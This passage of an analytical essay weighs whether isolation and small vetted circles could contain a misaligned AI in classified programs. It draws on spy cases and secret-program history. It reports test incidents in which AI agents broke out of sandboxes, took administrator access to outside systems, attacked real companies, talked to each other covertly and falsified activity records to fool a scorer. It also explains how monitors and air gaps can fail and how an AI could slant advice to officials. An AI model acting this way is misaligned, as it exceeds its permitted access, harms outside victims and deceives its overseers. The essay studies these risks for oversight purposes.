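Isolation failed because the software service had to fetch packages from outside, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them get online through it. Once they could run a command on one part of Hugging Face's systems, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of its computers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

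OpenAI's staff had several warnings. In late May, a team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the software service, investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, and the tests resumed two days later. The leaders of incident response had not realized how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

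Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It linked the break-in to its agents on July 20, after another alert on July 19 and a match between stolen credentials in its files and ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

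By then, agents had also taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and set up connections that may have exposed some of it to the internet. An AI with enough control inside a network may be able to open it to outside connections, unless the network is physically disconnected.

METR has strong evidence of what the agents did, because its investigators read the messages and had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze. Its evidence on why isolation failed is weaker, because OpenAI set the dates the investigators could study and could redact their report, and they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. The explanation for the failure comes mainly from OpenAI, although its account includes a good deal that embarrasses the company.

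### Four Claude models and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that the company found among 141,006 test runs. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

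All four cases happened in exercises built by one contractor. Claude was told to break into a fictional target in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic says neither it nor the contractor knew. In one case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target, so Claude attacked the real company in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

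Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected nothing, and the January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months.

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is the best evidence for the containment effect in either company's account. OpenAI's agents had to find a new flaw to get out, but Claude used a connection that was already open. Closing it would have kept the same models, with the same instructions, inside the exercise. The cases are also a warning to any government that thinks its AI is isolated, because two specialist companies had relied on isolation that was not in place.

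Both OpenAI and Anthropic mistakenly relied on isolation to make it safe to run their models without the usual safeguards. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had been misinformed. By September it had changed its mind about Mythos 5, which had explained away strong signs that the internet was real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs, the model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

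Anthropic also ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, and the live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior. But a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The same false belief undermined the choice of safeguards, the model's caution and one of the monitors, so these layers did not fail independently.

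The UK AI Security Institute reported another Mythos 5 incident in August, but that incident provides little evidence about isolation because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### What would carry over to a classified network

None of these company and contractor test environments was an air-gapped classified network. On a network with no outside link, the flaw in OpenAI's software service would have let the agents reach only other machines on that network.

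Part of the OpenAI failure could still happen on an isolated network, which also needs shared services for software, files and logins. Agents could use these services to communicate without permission. If a government ran a separate copy of its AI for each compartment, the copies might exchange messages this way. Copies don't have to run at the same time to help each other. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

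The incidents don't show that an AI would try to escape in order to take over. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task. The cases also look worse than ordinary use because safeguards were missing. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

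However, these agents made little effort to avoid human attention. They crashed a service and filled it with messages. They did learn to falsify parts of their activity records, and METR found clear examples in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications it saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. A misaligned AI that wanted to deceive staff would have reason to attract much less attention, and on an isolated network those staff might have little evidence besides the activity records.

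### How malware has crossed air gaps

In 2008, malicious code got into the US military's classified systems from a flash drive that someone had plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. William Lynn, then the deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the breach two years later and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The code had spread unnoticed on both classified and unclassified systems, where it could send data to foreign-controlled servers. The military banned removable drives for more than a year, then allowed them again with restrictions because people needed a way to move data.

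Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, infected the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though they had no internet connection. It probably got in on a removable drive or a contractor's equipment. The worm made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged responsibility.

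In both cases the air gap worked as designed, and a person carried the malware across. Any network that people use needs software updates, new data and repairs, and its users need to take results out of it.

The attackers in these cases were trying to break in from outside, whereas a contained AI would be trying to get something out. This is harder in one way, because a frontier model's weights are much larger than malware, and a small program that the AI smuggled out instead would have to work without its help. Stuxnet's makers faced the same difficulty and built the worm to act on its own. But the AI also has an advantage, because staff deliberately take its work out of the building, including any software that officials ask it to write for other networks.

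The same air gap can protect a vault much better than an office network, because each transfer across the gap is another chance for something harmful to get through. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each transfer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying something harmful past the inspectors. A research site that makes one transfer a week then has about a 0.5 percent chance of at least one failure in a year. For a busy network with a hundred transfers a day, the chance is about 97 percent.

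### What the developer can no longer see

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct what their models had done because they had the transcripts. A company that hands over a model for use on a classified network may lose that ability.

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. A federal judge ruled mostly in the company's favor in August 2026, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security work. A safeguard gave each of the military's prompts a risk score, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the prompts or the scores. Once a model was deployed, the company could not access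 it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract.

Anthropic had a motive to emphasize how little access it had, since the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage its models during military operations. But the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had more access than it claimed, and backed away from the accusation. Anthropic's lack of access is therefore unusually well established for a fact about classified AI.

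The accusation also helps explain why a military might want to keep developers out. A link that lets a company watch and update its model could let the company, or anyone who hacked it, interfere. It would also give a misaligned AI another channel to use. A deployed Claude model is static, so people use the same version that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested.

Isolation is a disadvantage when the developer discovers a fault after delivering the model. If Anthropic found that a model on a classified network shared Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence, it could search its own transcripts for examples but not the Pentagon's. It would have to warn the department and rely on staff there to know what to look for. Any correction would need a completely new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers would test without Anthropic's supervision. That could be slow. Kahn told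 Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months."

Until then, much of the monitoring falls to the users. They learn a model's typical mistakes through experience, and Kahn worries that people used to Claude will keep checking for its errors while the replacement makes different ones. Vincent reported in September that the military was starting to deploy models tuned for its own use, so experience with the commercial versions may not help much. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the department wanted "minimal refusal rates". Soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about weapons, but a model that rarely refuses has one less safeguard if the isolation fails.

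OpenAI negotiated a closer role for itself. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. The company controls the safety software around them and can update the classifiers that flag forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this lets it check for itself that the military respects its limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

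If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see considerably more than Anthropic could. But the description comes from OpenAI, which published it a day after reaching a deal that critics were already attacking. OpenAI doesn't say how many cleared researchers there are, whether they can read users' conversations, or who they may tell if they find a problem. The limits it describes also concern what the military does with the AI, so a classifier that looks for illegal surveillance would probably not notice an AI slanting its advice on a budget.

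OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Breaking Defense reported on the May agreements with eight companies but didn't mention any such terms. The developer of an open-source model may have no role once somebody has downloaded it.

Having a company's cleared staff work on site is probably the best compromise between isolation and monitoring, as it is for outside evaluators. Every new classifier still has to be brought in across the gap, and the staff may be unable to discuss what they find with the colleagues who know the model best.

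### How large is the containment effect?

Isolation almost certainly lowers the risk of an AI takeover, but it is unclear by how much. The effect is probably large at a research site with a true air gap, few users and little traffic in or out. It would be very hard for today's models to copy themselves out or hire help online from there. The effect is probably much smaller on a classified network with a million users, constant software updates and AI agents working across many systems, because an AI there has less need to get out.

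Published cases are weak evidence of how often isolation fails. Governments usually hide breaches of classified networks, and nobody announces the attacks that an air gap prevented. Anthropic found seven harmful runs in an enormous number of transcripts, but most of those transcripts came from tasks that gave Claude no reason to attack anyone, so they don't show how often isolation fails when a model has such a reason. Nobody in these cases observed an AI that wanted to escape, understood the barriers and was willing to wait for a good opportunity. Isolation might work less well against such an AI, especially one more capable than today's.

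A government could learn more by attacking its own barriers. OpenAI now recommends using AI agents to test continually whether an environment's defenses still hold. Such testing might have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests before Claude used it. A classified program could do the same, although a misaligned AI running the tests would learn where the weaknesses were and might not report them all.

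## Can a small, vetted circle be manipulated?

An AI behind a perfect air gap can still talk to the officials it advises. The closest evidence on whether it could manipulate them comes from members of the public whom chatbots tried to persuade, military cadets who received wrong advice from a machine, and spies who held security clearances.

### Persuasion experiments on the public

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8 points compared with a control group. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by nearly 11 points.

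Extra training for persuasion could matter more than model size. In one method, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model's. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

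*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a machine. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with examples of what the AI would have said narrowed the gap but did not close it.

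The AI also did better when real money was involved. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers by about 7.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A secret program could impose the same limits, but officials who wanted a long analysis would dislike them, and even with them the AI was as persuasive as a trained champion.

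Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In an August 2025 experiment on immigration, chatbots were more persuasive than short videos of a human advocate. The models never refused to argue the side the researchers assigned.

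These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore gives an AI little lasting influence, but an AI adviser can talk to the same person again the next day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

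### From volunteers to senior officials

In these experiments, the experts were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were online volunteers who spent a few minutes with a stranger and had little at stake. A senior official might consult the same AI for months about decisions she has to make and defend. Nobody can calculate from a 12-point shift in a survey how likely she is to approve the wrong general.

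An official may be harder to persuade because she usually knows her subject well and has staff who can check a claim. In a 2026 study, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. An official also knows she is talking to a machine, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

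Other differences favor the AI. The official has asked for its opinion, so it doesn't have to overcome the resistance people feel toward a canvasser. If she likes two candidates about equally, it may also need to shift her view only slightly.

The AI would have much more information about an official than the test models had about their participants, but it isn't clear how much this would help. In the 2025 study, giving a model personal information added less than half a point on average, and never more than one point. This is evidence against the fear that an AI could find the perfect argument for each person. Still, the models had only a participant's initial opinion, a written explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. After six months of conversation, an AI might have learned which claims an official accepts without checking.

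Experiments that measure how far opinions move would also miss much of the effect of flattery, which can make people more confident in opinions they already hold. AI models can learn to flatter without having any hidden aim, because developers train them partly on what users like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable, and said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users.

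A misaligned AI could steer an official toward its own goals by responding warmly to the plans that serve them and with less enthusiasm to the rest. Praising all her plans would make her overconfident, but it wouldn't steer her toward any particular goal. Her subordinates may already hesitate to contradict her, so she might hear few objections from anyone. When OpenAI's model became too agreeable, a huge number of users could compare their experiences and complain, whereas five officials might just have felt appreciated and not noticed a problem.

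### When the machine is wrong

An AI can also mislead people without persuading them of anything, if they just accept its answers. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Their case studies include Army and Navy air defense.

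The closest experiment on security staff is Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

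In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, according to a statistical model that adjusted for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets did much better than the public, but they still sometimes followed wrong advice, even though they could check the answer against a picture.

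Part of the difference may come from timing, since the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people knew more about AI. The researchers argue that the comparison is still fair. Cadets also aren't senior officials, and Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

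Another result is less reassuring for a secret program. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time for the advisers described as well tested, against 4.6 percent for the others. Kahn and colleagues see this as sensible because people ought to trust a tested system more. But they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so in this experiment the label did not indicate accuracy. If a misaligned AI passed its secret tests, officials who had learned to trust tested systems would trust it more too.

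A record of accuracy also seems to make users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Teaching officials to distrust machines is also risky. In 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

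Better training might help people judge when to listen to an AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants did a short exercise in which they played an AI model in training. The exercise made the odds of an AI then persuading them 42 percent lower, so an AI that would otherwise have persuaded half of them would persuade about 37 percent. The result was only just statistically significant, and officials would need the benefit to last for years.

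### Three spies with security clearances

Governments have much more experience with vetted people who secretly serve a foreign power. Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency all held sensitive jobs while spying, and official reviews later examined how they had gone undetected for so long.

CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the spring of 1985 and continued until his arrest in February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that he may have received about $2.5 million. On a salary of less than $70,000, he bought a Jaguar and paid cash for a $540,000 house. A colleague reported his new wealth in late 1989. Investigators matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official in 1992, and a year later the FBI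 found a note to his Russian handlers in his trash.

Vetting did not catch Aldrich Ames, who passed lie detector tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. According to the CIA Inspector General, investigators had prepared a thorough background report before the second test, but the examiners never received it. The Inspector General called Ames a careless spy and blamed the long delay in catching him on an inadequate search.

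Hanssen spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) found that in 25 years he never took a lie detector test or filled in a financial disclosure form. He attended mass every day, was strongly anti-Communist and did not spend conspicuously, so the signs that exposed Ames would have been little help in catching him. The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA employee and identified Hanssen only after it received information naming him in late 2000. It arrested him two months before he was due to retire.

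Montes worked for Cuba for nearly 17 years. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, and she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency the next year. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) includes a photograph of her receiving an award from George Tenet, then the deputy head of US intelligence. The FBI's public history of the case says a colleague reported a suspicion about her in 1996. A security officer interviewed her, but she admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away. Four years later he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and reported her to the bureau. Agents arrested her in September 2001.

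These are some of the worst espionage cases in American history, so they show how badly vetting can fail but not how often it fails. Most people with clearances never spy.

### Did compartments help?

Better compartments would have prevented some of the damage, because the filing systems did not enforce the rules limiting what Hanssen and Ames should have known. As a new arrival in New York, Hanssen spent hours reading Soviet espionage files that had nothing to do with his job. He later had a computer link to thousands of secret FBI documents he didn't need, and used it to check whether he was under investigation. Ames was surprised to find that his computer access included cases involving double agents.

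In June 1985, Ames wrapped more than five pounds of secret messages in plastic bags and carried them out of CIA headquarters. After losing many of its Soviet sources that year, the CIA tightened its compartments in January 1986, too late to protect the sources he had already betrayed.

Compartments also slowed the search. In 1986 the CIA assigned only four officers to explain its losses, partly to avoid alerting a possible mole (a spy inside the agency). Some senior managers kept their distance because they were suspects themselves. The Inspector General concluded that excessive compartmentation had widened the gap between the office looking for the mole and the one running the lie detector tests. Still, he blamed senior managers most, for paying too little attention and assigning too few people. Understaffing the financial inquiry was enough by itself to cause a delay of at least two years.

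A compartment ought to make a traitor easier to find, because it limits the list of suspects. Ames had access to every case that went wrong, but in the early years of the search nobody drew up a full list of people with that access. Such lists are hard to keep. In 2005 the Pentagon was still setting up a central registry of everyone with access to its special access programs, and its Office of the Inspector General urged it to continue.

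Secrecy even hindered learning from these failures. A House committee told the Pentagon's inspectors to model their Montes review on the earlier reports about Ames and Hanssen. The inspectors repeatedly asked for the classified Hanssen report but were refused.

### A captured official may have nothing to hide

Ames, Hanssen and Montes knew they were working for foreign governments, but an official who acts on a misaligned AI's advice may believe she is serving her country. She receives no payments and has no secret meetings. If a lie detector examiner asks whether she works for anyone else, she can truthfully say no. A background check designed to find debts, foreign contacts or divided loyalties could find nothing wrong.

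An official who doesn't know that an AI has misled her is in some ways easier to investigate than a spy. Ames deliberately left meetings with Soviet officials out of his reports, but she has no reason to conceal anything. She might hand over her notes and change her mind when someone shows her the evidence. The government can also record everything she and the AI say to each other, because they communicate on a computer it controls. The CIA had no transcripts of Ames's meetings with his handlers in Vienna, Bogotá and Caracas.

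However, someone has to read those words. The FBI's computer system could record which files Hanssen searched for, but the FBI didn't review such records unless someone made an allegation. An AI's slanted advice might never prompt an allegation, because the person receiving it has no complaint.

### Ten people or ten thousand

Reading everything an AI tells its users is far more practical when there are ten users than when there are ten thousand. Suppose each official receives 20 answers a day of 300 words, about the average length in the 2026 experiments. Ten officials would receive 60,000 words a day, which one reviewer could read in about four hours. Ten thousand users would require 500 reviewers working full days. A small program can also test each official regularly with deliberately wrong advice.

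A reviewer who reads the logs would probably catch crude manipulation, such as threats or an appeal for secrecy, but is less likely to catch an omission. To notice one, the reviewer would need to investigate the question separately and compare the results. This takes far more than four hours a day, although a small program could do it for its most important decisions.

The ten are also more alike than ten thousand users would be. They have passed the same vetting, work on the same mission and consult the same AI, so an argument that misleads one may mislead the others too. Ten thousand users would include more people who have unusual knowledge or tend to disagree.

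The search for Ames shows how much a narrow outlook can hinder even capable and loyal people. Its leader resisted adding staff she didn't consider qualified, and the team relied heavily on analyzing past operations. The CIA Inspector General called this view of the work "unduly cramped". He found that nobody else in the counterintelligence center would have thought to examine Ames's finances if one investigator, on loan from another office, had not suggested it.

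A small circle is easier to protect than a large one from an AI that tries to charm, pressure or bribe its members, if someone actually monitors them. Vetting offers very little protection against an AI that is usually right and occasionally slants an answer. Against that kind of AI, a small circle helps mainly because it makes independent checks of important advice practical. Ten officials who rely on guards and lie detector tests could be easier to mislead than a larger group whose members get their information from different sources.

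## Who would notice that something is wrong?

If a misaligned AI slanted its advice to ten officials and none of them noticed, someone else would have to catch it. That person would need to see the advice, know enough to recognize the slant, and reach someone with the power and the will to act. Secrecy makes each of these steps harder. Even so, the number of people involved may be a poor measure of oversight, because people who can't read the logs won't find problems in them, however many people there are.

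Nobody has published an account of a secret AI program that went wrong. The closest well-documented case is an American surveillance program with a hidden legal fault.

### One lawyer for a secret program

In the weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept certain international communications without a court order if the agency had reason to believe that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. He also authorized other activities that stayed secret for longer, and he renewed the whole program about every 45 days. Congress later told the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the program, and their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes how few people were in a position to question it.

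Bush personally decided every request to give access to someone who didn't help run the program. Until May 2003, only three people at the Justice Department outside the FBI had access: Attorney General John Ashcroft, the intelligence lawyer James Baker, and John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the rest of the government what the law allows. Yoo alone wrote the legal opinions supporting the program. His office normally puts its opinions through rigorous peer review, but even his supervisor, Jay Bybee, didn't know about these and eventually learned of Yoo's work from the press.

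People trusted the program partly because others had approved it. Michael Hayden, who ran the National Security Agency, took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the program was lawful. Ashcroft had signed on the day he first heard of it, before Yoo had written any opinion that dealt with it directly. Yoo's later opinions described some of the activities inaccurately, and Ashcroft eventually wrote that he had been certifying the program with a mistaken impression of what it did. The agency's own lawyers also supported the program, but the Justice Department's approval depended on Yoo's work alone.

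Each renewal came with an assessment of the terrorist threat, and staff came to call these documents the "scary memos". The CIA analysts who wrote the early assessments weren't in the program and didn't know what their work was for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph, which he recalled first came from a senior White House official. If a draft didn't make a compelling case for renewal, the agency's lawyers asked the analysts for more.

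The analysts may well have been right about the threat, but they couldn't object to a use they had never heard of. Similarly, an engineer might test how well an AI summarizes reports without knowing that an official is using the summaries to choose targets.

The program did have auditors. The National Security Agency's inspector general reviewed a sample of the files on surveillance targets and found no evidence of intentional misuse. But the inspector general was checking whether staff followed the President's authorization, and the fault was in the authorization itself. Auditors of a secret AI program could likewise confirm that everyone obeyed the rules in its safety case without testing the assumptions behind the safety case.

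The limits on access also kept out specialists who would have known what to ask. Prosecutors may have to give defendants evidence that could help the defense, and by 2002 the department knew that the secret intercepts might include some. It gave this problem to Yoo in 2003, but no lawyer who handled terrorism prosecutions joined the program until mid-2004. At the CIA, the first people admitted included too many senior managers and too few analysts who could have used the information. A secret AI program that fills its few places by rank may end up with the same imbalance.

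### What two newcomers found

Yoo left the department in May 2003, and the White House picked Patrick Philbin to replace him as adviser on the program. Philbin persuaded the Vice President's counsel to let Jack Goldsmith into the program. Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel that October.

Both became worried about Yoo's reasoning. A 1978 law generally required the government to get a court order for this kind of surveillance. Yoo had argued that Congress didn't mean the law to restrict the President in wartime, but he hadn't mentioned that it allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war. That limit suggests that Congress had considered wartime and did mean to restrict the President then. Yoo had also left out a leading Supreme Court case on the President's powers. The law and the case were public, but for a year and a half almost nobody with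 the legal training to notice these omissions was allowed to read the opinions.

Getting the fault corrected took longer than finding it. Philbin took his concerns to Ashcroft in August 2003, and he and Goldsmith raised theirs at the White House in December. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, gained access to the program early in 2004 and agreed with them. On March 6 they told the White House that some activities had to stop. Three days later, Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that he would risk "thousands" of lives if he didn't approve the program.

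By then Ashcroft was in intensive care. On the evening of March 10, the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the President's chief of staff brought the renewal to his bedside for him to sign. Ashcroft repeated the legal objections and said that Comey was now in charge. Bush renewed the program the next morning anyway, with Gonzales's certification in place of the Attorney General's.

Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted letters of resignation. On March 12, Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone. According to Comey, the President seemed not to have heard the full extent of the objections, although his staff had known about them for weeks. Five days later Bush modified some of the activities and discontinued others.

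The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and concluded that the White House's limits on access had undermined the department's ability to do its job. Yoo and Ashcroft didn't give interviews, so the account of the early years lacks their side, but the omission of legal references is evident from the documents. Keeping the circle very small had let the department approve activities for more than two years that it later decided it couldn't defend, and two or three new readers were enough to find the problem.

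### Lawmakers who knew and didn't object

Some members of Congress had known about the program almost from the start. The White House briefed four leaders of the intelligence committees on October 25, 2001. Hayden and his successor held 17 briefings for members and their aides before newspapers revealed part of the program in December 2005. Hayden told the Inspectors General that nobody at his briefings suggested stopping it.

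The White House called in eight congressional leaders on March 10, 2004, a few hours before the hospital visit, but invited nobody from the Justice Department. Gonzales said the leaders agreed that the program should continue, but three of them, Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, later denied that there had been a consensus. The leaders had no chance at the meeting to question the lawyers who had found the fault. Only eight members of Congress may learn of a waived special access program at the Pentagon, and they too would probably hear about it mainly from the people who ran it.

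The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, told Congress even less. *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), a podcast transcript, says that seven lawmakers learned the secret. Officials told Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, and two other House leaders in February 1944 and four senators that June, well over a year after the Army had taken charge of the work. Aschenbrenner's claim that Congress wasn't informed is nearly right, as is Kokotajlo's claim that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did.

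Officials told seven congressional leaders about the Manhattan Project because it needed money. Congress approved $800 million for it in 1944 without realizing, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The leaders had the money buried in larger spending bills and told their colleagues that it was for the war and beyond questioning, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. The seven therefore did more to keep the secret than to oversee the project.

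One senator did notice something odd. Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, asked about a suspicious plant in 1943, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman became Vice President in January 1945 and still didn't learn what the plant was for until Roosevelt died that April. (His predecessor as Vice President, Henry Wallace, had known about the project.)

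Soviet intelligence was much better informed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the first test. Kokotajlo's comparison is therefore fair for nearly all of the 531 members of Congress at the time, and on technical matters probably for the seven as well. But the leak didn't improve oversight, because the Soviet Union had no reason to tell Congress what it knew.

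Truman's questions began with spending that nobody would explain. A secret program to train a frontier model from scratch might attract similar questions, but one that adapted a model the government already had might cost too little for anyone to ask.

### How long does a secret last?

Perhaps a secret program's faults would come out anyway, because somebody always talks. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to calculate how long this takes. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, started with the yearly risk of a leak, φ, calculated as before from the number of people *N* and each person's yearly chance *p* of talking:

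φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

He then put the chance that the secret is out by year *t* at

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*φ).

He estimated *p* from scandals that had become public, including the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. One of his values for *p* is about four in a million. At that rate, a secret shared by 30,000 people has about a 43 percent chance of coming out within five years, while one shared by 50 people has about a 0.1 percent chance.

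Grimes was mainly interested in popular conspiracy theories, which would need huge numbers of people to stay silent. He estimated that a faked Moon landing would have been exposed in 3.7 years, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*.

The mathematics has problems. Grimes also applied his formula to groups that shrink as members die, which makes φ change over time. Suppose that φ is 0.1 for five years and then drops, reaching 0.01 in year ten. The original formula gives a 39 percent chance that the secret is out by year five but only 10 percent by year ten, which is impossible, since a secret that is out can't become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced *t*φ with the sum of the risk over the whole period:

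*L* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(*s*) d*s*).

The results for groups of constant size don't change, but even for those groups the formula treats φ, a probability, as a rate. Because φ can't be greater than 1, the model never gives more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know the secret. The error makes little difference for the smaller groups. If we multiply together everyone's yearly chance of staying silent, the 43 percent for 30,000 people becomes 45 percent.

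A more serious problem is that nobody knows *p*, each person's yearly chance of talking. One critic in PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016) wrote that without the flawed equations only a standard probability curve was left, and called the values Grimes put into it "completely unsupportable". *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique, points out that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed. Grimes could learn only from secrets that had come out, so he may have overestimated *p*. But if *p* is one in a thousand, the figure used earlier for leaks, the five-year risk for 50 people is about 22 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

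It is also unclear whom to count. About 75,000 workers lived at Oak Ridge, one of the Manhattan Project's main sites, but few knew they were helping to build a bomb.

For a secret AI program, the model is most relevant to a human takeover, because the people planning one know what they are hiding. Even then, a few dozen loyal people could probably keep quiet for several years unless *p* is much higher than Grimes thought. The model is almost no use for a misaligned AI that slants its advice, because nobody can leak the problem if no human has noticed it.

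### The government's tests for new models

The public currently has little way to check how the federal government tests whether a frontier model is dangerous. The benchmarks for judging models under Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, which President Trump issued in June 2026, are classified. The White House has also not published its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release.

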